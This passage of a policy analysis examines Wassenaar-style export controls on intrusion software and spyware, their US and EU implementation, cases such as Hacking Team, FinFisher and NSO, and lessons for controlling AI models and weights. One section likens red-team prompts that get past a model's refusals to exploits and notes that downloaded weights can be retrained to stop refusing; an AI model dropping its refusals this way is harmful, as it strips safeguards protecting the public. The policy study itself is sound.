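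All 41 members had to agree to any change, and more than half of them belonged to the European Union, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*. The December 2016 plenary kept the technology control but narrowed the wording for the tools, replacing "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control". Katie Moussouris, a security entrepreneur who advised the American delegation, told Abdollah (2016), in *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*, that the new wording focused the rule on code for controlling malware rather than on ordinary defensive tools. BIS's later accounts date this change to 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement lists it among its 2016 amendments.

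The United States tried again under a new president, and the December 2017 plenary added exemptions for software updates and security work. It kept the technology control but added a note limiting it.

| Entry | 2013 wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 (systems and software) | "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software |
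| 4.D.4 (updates) | No exemption | Exempts software limited to updates that the system's owner or administrator authorises, if the updated program is neither intrusion software nor a 4.D.4 tool |
| 4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c (technology) | No exemption for security work | Exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, though authorities may still check compliance |

The revision helped some of the objectors much more than others. A malware sandbox communicates with intrusion software but doesn't usually command it, so the new wording probably no longer covers it. Penetration-testing tools and programs that write exploits automatically still generate and deliver exploits, so both remain within 4.D.4. Moussouris's description of the change was therefore rather generous. The exemption for updates answered a complaint by Bratus and McGuire about companies that repair old software without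 its original maker's help, sometimes by using an exploit to install the repair.

The note on technology had the largest effect on research. It defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. It defines cyber incident response as exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. A researcher no longer needs a licence to send a foreign manufacturer an exploit and a written explanation of how it works. Symantec's work with Europol in 2015 against Ramnit, a criminal network that had infected more than 3.2 million computers, would probably qualify as incident response.

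Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why. The same pages might still need a licence if the researcher used them to teach a class of paying foreign students. The negotiators solved part of the problem by adding purpose to a list entry, which is normally meant to describe an item. They did not change the definition of intrusion software.

### The American rule of 2021 and 2022

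BIS took almost four more years to put the revised text into American law. It published an interim rule on 21 October 2021, put it into effect in March 2022 and issued a final version that May. The new rule dropped the presumption of denial and the special demand for source code. BIS still required a licence for exports to most countries, but it created a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Exporters that meet its conditions do not have to apply for a licence.

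The conditions concern the destination, the customer and the use. As set out in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, ACE is unavailable in these cases:

- The item is going to a country under a US embargo or one that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism.
- The customer is a government body in any of the countries that cause the United States concern over security, weapons proliferation or an arms embargo. There are small allowances for incident response teams and police in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
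- The customer is a private party in a country of security concern, such as China, or in one under an arms embargo. American subsidiaries, banks, insurers and civilian medical institutions can still receive intrusion items, and other private parties can receive items for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on an information system without the permission of its owner, operator or administrator.

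The last condition distinguishes authorised from unauthorised use, which the 2013 definition did not do. It separates a penetration tester working with a client's permission from a government that puts spyware on a dissident's phone. On a plain reading, a company selling a spyware control server cannot use ACE even for a friendly police force, because the police will use the spyware without the owner's permission, so the company would have to apply for a licence. BIS put the same condition into its exception for encryption products because an exporter could otherwise add an encryption function to a hacking tool and use that exception instead.

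ACE also resolves most of the complaint about foreign staff and students. Under ACE, a Chinese graduate student in an American laboratory can receive controlled information unless the student is acting for a government, but an Iranian student cannot. Disclosing a flaw to the people who will fix it doesn't depend on ACE, because the 2017 note removes the technical information from the control, even when the recipient is a foreign government. The note does not cover the hacking tools themselves.

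BIS received 12 comments on the interim rule. Several called the term "government end user" vague, so BIS added a list of examples. Besides ministries, armies and police forces, the term now includes utilities, transport operators and arms companies that a government wholly or partly owns. Partial ownership means at least 25% of the voting shares, or the power to appoint most of the board. Banks and hospitals on the favoured list do not count as government users. An exporter therefore needs a licence to send a penetration-testing tool to a Chinese telephone company with a 30% state shareholding, but not to a Chinese state bank.

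The term also includes anyone acting on a government's behalf. One commenter warned that companies would have to check a researcher's government connections before discussing a flaw. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement, because governments could otherwise obtain tools through intermediaries. BIS also refused to widen the definitions of vulnerability disclosure and incident response, although commenters had pointed out that researchers share information about flaws without a particular repair in mind. It thought that much of this sharing needed no licence and promised to explain the limits in its guidance.

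BIS described ACE as authorising exports to most destinations, but DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called it "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. A sale to a private company in Germany should be easy, but for a sale in Asia or the Middle East, the exporter may have to find out who owns the customer and what the customer plans to do. The exporter bears the risk of getting this wrong.

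The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) estimated that the rule would lead to 170 new applications a year, costing exporters $2,520 in total. BIS based this on customs records of shipments and on general trade statistics. Such records are a poor measure of the emails and conversations that had worried Google, and the cost estimate covers only the time spent filling out the form. When a commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, BIS replied that nobody had offered a better one.

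### Drafting faults and commercial interests

The control on technology for developing intrusion software was badly drafted because it covered knowledge that defenders have to exchange. People without a commercial interest, including Bratus and American officials, agreed that it did, and all 41 members eventually accepted an exemption. The original phrase "communication with" had a similar fault, because it described a malware sandbox at least as well as a spyware server.

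BIS chose to require licences for mass-market tools, refuse exceptions for a company's own subsidiaries and presume against approving licences for zero-day products. The Wassenaar text required none of this. These choices probably account for a large share of the licences that Google and Symantec expected to need, and BIS could have corrected them without asking any other state.

The companies' commercial interest shows most clearly in how far they wanted to go. McGuire warned that the rules would devastate an American industry that led a $75 billion world market, and would give an advantage to competitors in countries with looser rules. These are reasonable concerns for a company, but they are different from the security of its customers. McGuire also told Congress that workable exemptions were impossible to develop, and recommended criminal law and sanctions instead. The Wassenaar members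 agreed on exemptions less than two years later.

The fall from 264 comments to 12 suggests that most objectors could accept the control once these faults were fixed, even though the definition of intrusion software, which many had called hopelessly broad, had not changed. The comparison is imperfect because six years had passed and some opponents may have lost interest. On balance, the objectors were right about the main faults in the text and the draft, but they exaggerated the damage and how hard it would be to repair.

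McGuire was not aware of any consultation with the American security industry while negotiators were writing the 2013 text. Seventeen months after the plenary adopted the control, BIS asked companies how it would affect their research. By then, any change to the wording needed the consent of every member, which made the control slow to fix.

### Ordinary AI work under a broad entry

A future entry that applied the 2013 approach to a military use of AI might cover software specially designed to make a model identify military targets, together with technology for developing that ability. Armies and their suppliers would need licences, as intended, but people who test whether models can identify such targets might need them too.

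A safety tester checking whether a model can identify missile launchers in satellite photographs collects labelled images, writes instructions and supporting software to get the best results from the model, and records which methods worked. A less thorough test would underestimate the danger. A good test is therefore also a partial guide to using the model for targeting, much as a good report on a software flaw is a partial guide to exploiting it. The model's developer could need a licence to send the test to an evaluator abroad or show it to a foreign colleague in the same office.

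Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do things its developer has trained it to refuse, is even closer to exploit research. A prompt that gets past the refusal works like an exploit, and a program that writes such prompts automatically would be like an exploit generator. An exemption modelled on the 2017 note would cover a report to the developer, who can retrain the model, but it would not clearly cover two red teams that compare methods, or a course for new testers. It may also be of little use for open-weight models, because it would cover information that helps someone fix a problem, and the developer cannot recall and fix copies that other people have downloaded.

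Open research would be less likely to need a licence, since export rules generally exempt published work. But this exemption would favour researchers who publish everything over those who hold back dangerous details. Security researchers had the same problem when they agreed to keep flaws in industrial equipment secret. A team that discovered how to turn an ordinary model into a capable targeting system might prefer to tell only a few developers and evaluators, but would then need a licence. A presumption of denial for the most dangerous capabilities would make this problem worse, because those capabilities most need testing.

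Restrictions on AI models might affect fewer people than those on intrusion software. An exploit researcher needs only a copy of the program, whereas anyone who tests a hosted model depends on its provider for access. A government could therefore cover much of this work with one exception for testing that the provider has authorised. Researchers who use open-weight models work independently, as exploit researchers do, and would need a separate exception.

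Only part of BIS's 2021 solution would transfer to AI models. Exceptions for subsidiaries, foreign staff and favoured customers would work much as they do in ACE. The condition about the owner's permission would not, because a military analyst who uses a model to find targets may have permission from both the model's provider and the computer's owner. The consent of the people photographed would not distinguish military use either, because the people in most satellite images that civilians use have not consented. An AI exception would have to refer to the military use itself, and the exporter would have to know about that use.

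## What licensing did to the spyware trade

The EU began applying the 2013 entries in January 2015, seven years before the American rule took effect, so most of the evidence about their results is European. It consists of annual licence counts, which cover hundreds of exports in little detail, and detailed histories of a few companies that may not be typical.

### Licences and refusals in the EU

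*Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) compiles the EU's published figures for 2015 to 2022. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) adds figures for 2024. The table below includes phone interception equipment, such as devices that imitate a mobile phone mast. The Wassenaar states added this equipment to their control list in 2012, and it accounts for most of the licences.

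| Year | Intrusion items | Internet surveillance systems | Phone interception equipment | Refusals, all surveillance items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | 10 | 98 | not available |
| 2016 | 25 | 3 | 111 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 8 | 168 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | 20 | 127 | not available |
| 2019 | 8 | 5 | 31 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 3 | 24 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1 | 96 | 35 |
| 2022 (applications) | 20 | 16 | 216 | 37 |
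| 2024 (applications) | 18 | not stated | 233 | 13 |

The item columns count licences up to 2021 and applications after that. The Commission's 2026 report gives only totals for 2023 (330 licences and 20 refusals). The Commission published the 2023 breakdown by product type separately, in July 2025.

European authorities have refused some sales. In 2017, the only year with a breakdown, they refused 13 exports of intrusion items and licensed 16. In 2019 they refused 81 surveillance exports of all kinds and licensed 44. Refusals have since become much rarer. In 2024 authorities issued 293 licences and refused 13, or about 4% of the cases they decided.

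This fall may have happened because authorities became more lenient, or because companies stopped applying for licences they expected to be refused. The second would be a success for the control, but the statistics would look the same in either case.

The licence counts are also a poor measure of trade. One licence may cover a single delivery or sales to dozens of countries. The intrusion entries cover advanced penetration-testing tools as well as spyware, and the EU doesn't publish how many licences went to each. Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data on surveillance items for 2022.

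In 2019, Wassenaar members added certain phone forensics tools, which extract data from locked devices, to the control list. At least 15 companies in the EU make forensics tools, but the EU recorded only two licences or applications for them in 2021 and 2022 combined. Bromley and Maletta suggest that many of these products may not meet the technical description in the control list.

The Swedish company MSAB sells tools around the world for extracting data from phones, usually ones that police already have in hand. These tools may fall outside the EU's export controls on surveillance technology. According to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Sweden's licensing authority explained that the EU's definition of cyber-surveillance items excludes tools not "specially designed" for covert surveillance.

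EU law requires the Commission to publish an annual report on applications to export surveillance items, covering the items, destinations and decisions. In its January 2024 guidelines, the Commission told member states to report items and destinations separately, on the grounds that combining them could reveal exporters' confidential business. The public can therefore learn that the 2024 applications concerned 71 destinations and that 18 of the applications were for intrusion items, but not where those items would have gone.

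Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU member states for the data they had sent to the European Commission. Seven supplied it, and eight licensing authorities replied that they had reported no such exports. The rest, including some of the largest exporters (France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain), refused or didn't answer.

Even these partial data include some troubling approvals. Bulgaria licensed exports of intrusion software, phone interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, after researchers had documented Azerbaijani authorities spying on journalists and activists. Poland licensed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. The Polish ministry said it had looked for a risk of human rights abuse and found none. The data do not identify the companies, products or users, so nobody outside the two governments can check whether these exports contributed to abuse.

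Britain and Switzerland publish enough detail to identify licences for surveillance products. The United States does not. An August 2025 law requires BIS to report on licences to Congress, but the public will see only aggregate statistics.

### The EU regulation of 2021

The data on Bulgaria and Poland come from after the EU tightened its rules with the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which was partly a response to repressive governments obtaining European surveillance products. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. Items on the EU's control list, which incorporates the Wassenaar list, need a licence in any case.

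Article 5 adds an end-use control for unlisted surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The licensing authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require one. Member states may also impose their own licence requirements on unlisted surveillance items and can agree on new controls together.

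In October 2024 the Commission published guidelines on how exporters should check a product, its buyer and its likely use. They include warning signs and examples of unlisted products that may call for vigilance, such as facial recognition, emotion recognition and location tracking. A general-purpose AI model would probably fall outside Article 5 even if an intelligence service used it to read intercepted messages, because its developer didn't design it specially for covert surveillance.

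Article 5 has had little visible effect. Four years after the regulation took effect, Bromley and Maletta knew of no case in which an authority had told a company to apply for a licence or a company had reported a risk. By October 2024 five states had introduced their own requirements, and the member states had never used the procedure for joint controls. Some notices may have stayed confidential, but Human Rights Watch criticises the article for relying heavily on companies to report risks that could lose them a sale.

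States must take into account the EU's common rules on arms exports for both listed and unlisted items. Those rules call for states to refuse an export if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item for repression. A government may have to defend a refusal in court, and the link to an abuse is harder to establish for spyware than for a rifle, because spyware only helps police identify whom to arrest. In April 2025 the EU extended the test to items that might "facilitate" repression. An AI model that sorts the data spyware collects is one step further from the arrest, so an equivalent rule for AI would need wording at least this broad.

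### Hacking Team

Italy restricted Hacking Team, the Milan company behind the Remote Control System spyware, before the EU entries applied. The economic development ministry was concerned about human rights and used an end-use control to make the company apply for a separate licence for every export. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, Hacking Team appealed to senior contacts in the government and security agencies and warned that the measure could destroy the company.

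The EU's controls on intrusion software took effect in January 2015. On 3 April the ministry gave Hacking Team a global authorisation, which allowed it to sell to 46 countries without seeking further approval. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked* names Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among them. The company was therefore freer to export after its product was added to the control list than before. In the EU's statistics, such an authorisation counts as one licence.

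In July 2015 hackers broke into Hacking Team and published its internal files, including its customers' names. Security Affairs' *Italian Government revoked Hacking Team’s global export license* reported that the ministry revoked Hacking Team's global authorisation at the end of March 2016, with immediate effect and two years before it was due to expire. The ministry cited "changed political circumstances" in some of the company's markets, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. The ministry named no country, but Italy was in a bitter dispute with Egypt, a Hacking Team customer, over the murder of Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher, in Cairo.

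Hacking Team stayed in business after Italy revoked its export licence. It could still sell within the EU and apply for individual licences to sell elsewhere, which its spokesman expected it to get, according to International Business Times' *Italy's Hacking Team loses license to sell abroad*. In 2019 the company got a new owner and became Memento Labs.

Hacking Team's response to the first Italian measure is good evidence that individual licences can hurt a spyware company, although the company had reason to exaggerate when it told officials that it might not survive. Its later decline is weaker evidence, because the leak had already embarrassed its customers and no one can say how much business it would have kept if Italy had left its authorisation in place.

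### FinFisher

The case against FinFisher, the Munich company that sold the FinSpy spyware, began outside the licensing system. In 2017 a fake website for the Turkish opposition movement offered a download that contained FinSpy. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) and three other organisations had experts analyse the software and filed a criminal complaint on 5 July 2019, according to ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023).

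Investigators looking into FinFisher searched 15 properties in October 2020, including offices in Germany and Romania. The company filed for insolvency in early 2022 and closed. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four of its former managing directors with deliberately breaking the licensing rules for dual-use goods. They allege that FinFisher signed a €5.04 million contract with Turkey's intelligence service in January 2015, had no German licence for the export, and hid the deal by routing it through a company it had set up in Bulgaria (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

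The complainants say the investigation brought FinFisher down. ECCHR writes that prosecutors seized the group's accounts and that the company then had to stop trading. Cybersecurity Help's *Former FinFisher execs charged with selling spyware to Turkey* instead reports that the insolvency prevented prosecutors from seizing the suspected proceeds. In both accounts, the company failed during a criminal investigation into its exports, so the investigation probably contributed, though FinFisher may have had other troubles.

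The licence requirement made the prosecution much simpler. Prosecutors need to prove that the managers knowingly exported a controlled product without permission, but not what Turkish officials did with it or that FinFisher intended harm. Without the 2013 entries, they would have had to find another offence, and selling surveillance software to a foreign government isn't generally a crime.

But the licensing system did not discover the alleged sale. The complaint came more than four years after the contract and depended on outsiders who had obtained the spyware and could recognise it. In 2024, EU states had only 415 full-time staff to administer controls on all dual-use items. The states imposed 144 penalties that year, but the European Commission doesn't say how many involved surveillance products.

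### NSO Group

NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus phone spyware, exports under Israeli licences. Israel adopts the Wassenaar lists without being a member, but Korzak notes that Israel's controls on intrusion software are less strict than the 2013 Wassenaar text.

Israeli licensing did not keep Pegasus from abusive customers. In July 2021 journalists began reporting that governments had used it against dozens of reporters, human rights activists and others. Human Rights Watch cites research identifying Azerbaijan as a likely customer, and says Rwanda has used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. A licence means only that the exporting government allowed the sale. A state that considers spyware exports useful to its diplomacy or industry can have a strict licensing procedure and still approve customers that a human rights group would refuse.

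NSO also had links to companies in the EU. In 2014 an American private equity firm took control of both NSO and Circles, a company that sells phone tracking and interception, and reportedly merged them. Circles exports from Bulgaria, where its current registration runs from 2023 to 2028. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the Bulgarian exports to Azerbaijan came from Circles, because the data do not name the exporters. In 2019 NSO's then owner, Novalpina Capital, said that NSO had export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus. Both governments denied it. Outsiders could not establish who was right, although the governments would have had a record of any licence.

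### Moving between jurisdictions

FinFisher reportedly moved its spyware work to offices outside the Wassenaar member states after they agreed the 2013 entries. The Israeli vendor QuaDream set up a subsidiary abroad to reach the European market once export controls restricted it at home, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, had companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. The Carnegie Endowment found that spyware companies open offices in EU states known for weak controls.

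Most of the surveillance industry is in countries that apply the Wassenaar dual-use list. Bromley and Maletta identified 188 makers of surveillance tools in 31 countries, 43 of them makers of spyware. At least 64 states apply the list, including many that are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and 95% of the 188 companies are based in them. China is the only country in the survey that does not apply it. A vendor that moves from Germany to Cyprus or the United Arab Emirates is still subject to the same entries on the list, but a different government decides whether to license its exports.

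Greece, a member of both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU, admitted in 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa to export Predator spyware to Madagascar. Adding more countries to the arrangement would therefore help less than its critics and supporters tend to assume. Making members' licensing decisions more alike would help more, but is politically harder.

Some companies stayed and complied. One European maker of internet surveillance systems saw advantages in export controls, including more political and economic support from its government. Developers of the largest AI models might find it harder to move than spyware vendors, who need little more than skilled staff and computers. But a small company that adapts an open-weight model for military customers could move as easily as a spyware vendor.

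Korzak also compares national practice in the EU and the United States. The EU adopted the entries quickly and later debated how much weight to give human rights. The American debate centred on the needs of cyber defence, while competition with China drove broader reforms of American export law. For several years, the American delay limited what the entries could achieve.

Korzak draws three lessons:

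- Export controls traditionally balance commercial interests against security. The spyware controls added the needs of cyber defence and human rights, and states rank these interests differently.
- The controls were so contentious that the American dispute held up international progress for years. Governments should therefore develop several tools at once and not depend on a single one.
- The controls have built-in limits, because they cover few products, bind only some countries and depend on national licensing. Assessing them properly would require systematic data on applications, approvals and refusals.

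The EU clearly controlled spyware exports years before the United States did, but it did not necessarily prevent more abuse, and several of its own governments reportedly used Pegasus. The American delay does not provide a useful natural experiment, because the SIPRI survey found only one spyware maker in the United States, against 16 in the EU, and there are no usable American licence figures to compare with the European ones.

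### Measures against named companies

From 2021 the United States also acted against individual spyware companies through BIS's Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that may not receive specified American items without a licence. In November 2021 BIS added NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, along with one company each from Russia and Singapore. It added four companies in the Intellexa group in July 2023.

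The listing restricts what NSO can buy from American suppliers but doesn't directly restrict where NSO can sell Pegasus. It also avoids two problems with the Wassenaar entries, because BIS needs neither a technical definition that separates spyware from security tools nor the agreement of 41 other states.

In March 2023 a presidential order limited the US government's own purchases of risky commercial spyware. In February 2024 the State Department announced visa restrictions for people who misuse such spyware or profit from its misuse. The Treasury imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa in March and September 2024. The EU has mainly targeted destination countries, restricting sales of monitoring equipment to Iran, Syria, Myanmar, Venezuela, Belarus and Russia.

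Bromley and Maletta write that the American measures are widely credited with a significant effect on the companies concerned, and that they worked better because the government coordinated them. The best evidence is that NSO tried to get off the Entity List, which suggests the listing was hurting it. The US government rebuffed that effort in May 2025. But NSO had other problems too. Sexton, in *What is Spyware and Why Should Policymakers Care?*, also mentions a growing number of lawsuits and a brand that had become toxic to governments and companies. In December 2024 an American judge held NSO liable for hacking 1,400 WhatsApp users.

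Governments can impose sanctions quickly and lift them just as quickly. In December 2025 the Treasury removed sanctions from three people it had linked to Intellexa. A Wassenaar entry is much harder to remove because every member must agree.

Sanctions also leave the demand for spyware intact. The Carnegie Endowment found that governments moved from older suppliers such as FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO, Cytrox and Candiru. It concluded that other vendors have enough financial motive to replace any sanctioned ones.

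The closest equivalent for AI would usually be a list of forbidden customers, since the leading American developers are the suppliers. Customers can get around such a list by using subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. This was legal because the restrictions did not cover the subsidiaries' use of AI services.

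Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to establish common standards for the whole market in commercial hacking tools. It brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Under its voluntary code of practice for states, published in April 2025, states should consider the risk of repression and license exports only for "a specific end-user and for a defined lawful and legitimate purpose". The code contains no list of products. The organisers planned a second code for industry.

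By September 2025, 26 states had endorsed the code, including the United States. Israel and India, home to 16 of the 43 spyware makers in the SIPRI survey, had not. Greece, Hungary and Italy endorsed it, so their future licensing decisions will be a fair test of whether the code changes anything.

### Did the controls stop anyone?

The spyware controls came back into the news after the US government briefly restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Atlantic Council argued the following month that country-based controls had failed for spyware because vendors relocate, and would fail for AI in the same way. It proposed keeping export controls but extending them to subsidiaries, resellers and investors, and tracking executives who reappear at new companies.

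European authorities refused 13 exports of intrusion items in 2017 alone, and some of those sales presumably never took place. The cruder version of the argument, that the controls stopped nobody, is therefore wrong about sales.

The claim is closer to the truth about buyers. The evidence that governments switched suppliers suggests that a determined customer with money could usually find another vendor. There is no well-documented case of a government going without commercial spyware because a licence was refused, but such a case would be hard to document, since neither the customer nor the vendor has reason to publicise it.

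The controls raised costs for some vendors. Hacking Team lobbied to escape individual licences, and prosecutors allege that FinFisher routed a sale through Bulgaria. The vendors probably passed these costs on to customers as higher prices or delays, but the licensing data don't include prices. A few months' delay could matter more to a military buying AI models than to a police force buying spyware, because the models improve so quickly.

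The FinFisher prosecution is the clearest result that depended on the controls. It was possible only because the company had a legal duty to apply for a licence and there was evidence that it had not. An approved sale also leaves a file naming the exporter, the product and the customer, which investigators can use if the customer abuses the product. The EU's secrecy about these files makes them much less useful to journalists and campaign groups, who started the FinFisher case.

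The effect on norms is harder to judge. Bromley and Maletta count 43 states that have committed to using export controls against surveillance sales that might enable violations of human rights or the laws of war. The 2013 entries may have helped to make spyware a recognised subject of export policy, but the Pegasus revelations probably did more to prompt the later commitments. A government can also accept the norm and still approve a sale. Bulgaria and Poland were bound by the EU's human rights criteria when they licensed the exports to Azerbaijan and Rwanda.

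Fully measuring how licensing affected the spyware trade would require knowing what vendors would have sold without the controls. The market kept growing after 2013, but demand was also rising as more communication became encrypted, and the market might have grown faster without the controls. Licence statistics leave out sales that companies never attempted and those they made illegally. Wassenaar members tell one another about dual-use exports they have refused to non-members, so they could reduce the uncertainty by checking whether the refused customers later acquired another company's spyware.

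## How model weights differ from the listed goods

Export licensing could affect FinFisher and Hacking Team because both sold to governments, knew each customer by name and kept working for their customers after the sale. The table compares spyware sold this way with an image intensifier tube, a file of model weights that anyone can download, and a hosted model, which stays on its provider's servers. The tube is a physical item on the dual-use list that amplifies faint light in night-vision devices.

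| | Image intensifier tube | Spyware product | Downloadable weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | High, since a factory must build each one | Low, but copies lose value quickly | Almost nothing | Customers receive no copy |
| Specificity to the controlled use | Moderate | High | Low | Low, unless the provider makes a military version |
| Number and identity of customers | Limited, and named on orders | Few, nearly all governments | Unlimited and mostly unknown | Often millions, known by their accounts |
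| Dependence on the vendor after sale | Low | High | None | Total |
| Ability to revoke | Poor | Fair | None | Immediate |
| Visibility to customs | Good | Poor, except for hardware | None | None, but the provider can keep records |

A government that wants a thousand intensifier tubes has to buy or build a thousand of them, so each refused licence makes that harder. With model weights, nearly all the cost is in producing the first copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on exports of chips and weights, states that training an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. Anyone who steals the resulting file can copy it and send it anywhere in the world at once. The bureau thought it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading further after even one diversion.

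Spyware is easy to copy too, but it becomes less effective as software makers repair the flaws it exploits. The files that hackers took from Hacking Team in 2015 included working exploits for Adobe Flash, and Adobe repaired the first flaw within days. No such repair can disable a copied model. It will fall behind newer models, but in five years it will still summarise intercepted messages as well as it does today.

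The second row concerns how closely an item is tied to the use that worries governments. Anderson's report for Access Now found that the 2013 entries applied to a narrow group of systems marketed specifically for intelligence work. Foundation models have no such focus. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that they make it easy to switch from civilian to military tasks. For example, a customer-support model can be adapted for intelligence analysis, and a medical diagnosis model for battlefield triage. Intensifier tubes fall in between. Soldiers and hunters both use them, but a list entry can cover only tubes that reach a measured level of performance.

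A spyware vendor has few enough customers for a licensing officer to investigate each one. A hosted model can have millions, and the provider knows them by their account details, payment records and internet addresses. A military buyer can buy through an intermediary, as spyware buyers sometimes have, and is harder to spot among so many customers. The publisher of downloadable weights may not even have users' account details, because people pass copies on.

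Spyware customers depend on their vendor because phone makers keep repairing the flaws that the spyware uses. If a government withdraws the vendor's licence and the updates stop, the customer's system gradually becomes less useful. The owner of an intensifier tube needs spare parts at most. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs nothing from the developer, who can sue a user for breaking the terms of use but has no access to the user's copy. The user can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that access to the weights makes this easier. The provider of a hosted model has far more power, because a customer whose account is closed keeps only the answers it has already received, though it can use those to train another model.

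Customs officers can't inspect intangible exports the way they inspect physical goods, although American law treats both alike, according to *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some spyware sales are visible because the vendor ships a server or an appliance such as FinFly ISP, but model weights travel as ordinary internet traffic. When a customer abroad uses a hosted model, no model file crosses the border, and lawyers disagree about whether that use is an export. But the provider's logs can be more informative than a customs declaration, because they may show what the customer did with the model as well as what it bought.

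### Software or technology?

CSIS notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement at first covered software mainly where it related directly to controlled hardware. Its lists have no category for model weights, so an exporter has to decide whether they count as software or as "technology" in the export-law sense.

The lists define software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions a computer can carry out. A complete model fits this definition because it includes code that tells the computer how to combine the weights with a user's input. A file of weights alone contains numbers and few or no instructions, so it looks more like technical data. In the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security described AI models as software programs but put weights in the technology group of the US control list. It formally withdrew the entry for weights in November 2026 through its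 rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

If a list entry covers the weights, whether they are classified as software or technology affects which exemptions apply. The EU's version of the list, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), exempts mass-market software but has no equivalent exemption for technology. A company that sold copies of a model to anyone without publishing the weights might therefore need a licence only if the weights were technology. Classification also matters under the American rules on deemed exports, which apply to technology and source code but not to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A laboratory in California that gave a foreign employee access to controlled weights would be more likely to need a licence if officials classified the weights as technology.

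Classifying a model as software or technology does not by itself bring it under control. Unless a list entry describes the model directly, the exporter must apply the "specially designed" test for software or the "required" test for technology. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann suggests looking for signs of the model's purpose at each stage of its development.

Brockmann thinks most basic machine-learning algorithms have too many applications to pass the "required" test, even if the finished model were controlled. Training data is better evidence of a model's purpose. Raw data enables nothing in particular until developers select, label and structure it to give the model the abilities they want. Because those choices also shape the trained weights, officials can use the choices to judge how far a model enables a controlled item's listed characteristics. Many arms producers collect and label their own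 data or commission a proprietary data set, and Brockmann thinks this makes their models easier to classify.

The "specially designed" and "required" tests can still give different answers. Suppose a company trains a model to distinguish armoured vehicles from lorries in pictures from a listed thermal camera. The labelled training pictures are good evidence that the company specially designed the model to work with the camera. But if the list controls the camera for its sensitivity, the model may not be "required", because it does not make the camera more sensitive, however useful it is to a gunner.

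The Munitions List may suit such a model better. It has separate entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22), and ML21 already includes software specially designed for military use in command, communications, control and intelligence. ML21 could plausibly cover a model retrained for a targeting staff, but not the general-purpose model it was built from.

Brockmann acknowledges that this method doesn't solve the problem of general-purpose models, which can end up in sensitive military systems even though nobody designed them for that. Controlling every transfer of such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. States also differ in how strictly they apply "specially designed", so the same model might need a licence in one country but not in another. Brockmann recommends that governments publish guidance on how they interpret both tests.

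### The exemption for published weights

These tests do not apply to most open-weight models. In the American rules, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software and technology from the Export Administration Regulations once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on their "further dissemination". Posting them on a public website is enough. The EU list has a similar exemption, and both exemptions apply whether weights are software or technology.

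A developer can in effect take a model out of the licensing system by publishing it. If an entry covered the weights, sending them privately to one foreign laboratory could require a licence, but publishing them for every laboratory in the world would not. The 2013 spyware entries had the same oddity, as the BlackShades case showed. Few spyware vendors could take advantage of it, because publishing an exploit helps software makers fix the flaw it exploits. A company that publishes model weights may lose some sales, but the model still works as well as before.

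Many developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. The weights probably still count as published, because the American rule concerns limits on sharing the material, and a licence can forbid military use while letting users share the file. If a licence barred users from sharing the weights, they might not count as published.

The exemption for published material is a policy choice, and the United States has made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software is still controlled, as are files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. The firearm exception is an interesting precedent for weights because it covers files that carry out a task when loaded into a machine. But these files have one obvious purpose, which makes the exception easy to define. An exception for weights would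 also have to take effect before publication, because people can keep sharing copies of a model after its developer removes the original.

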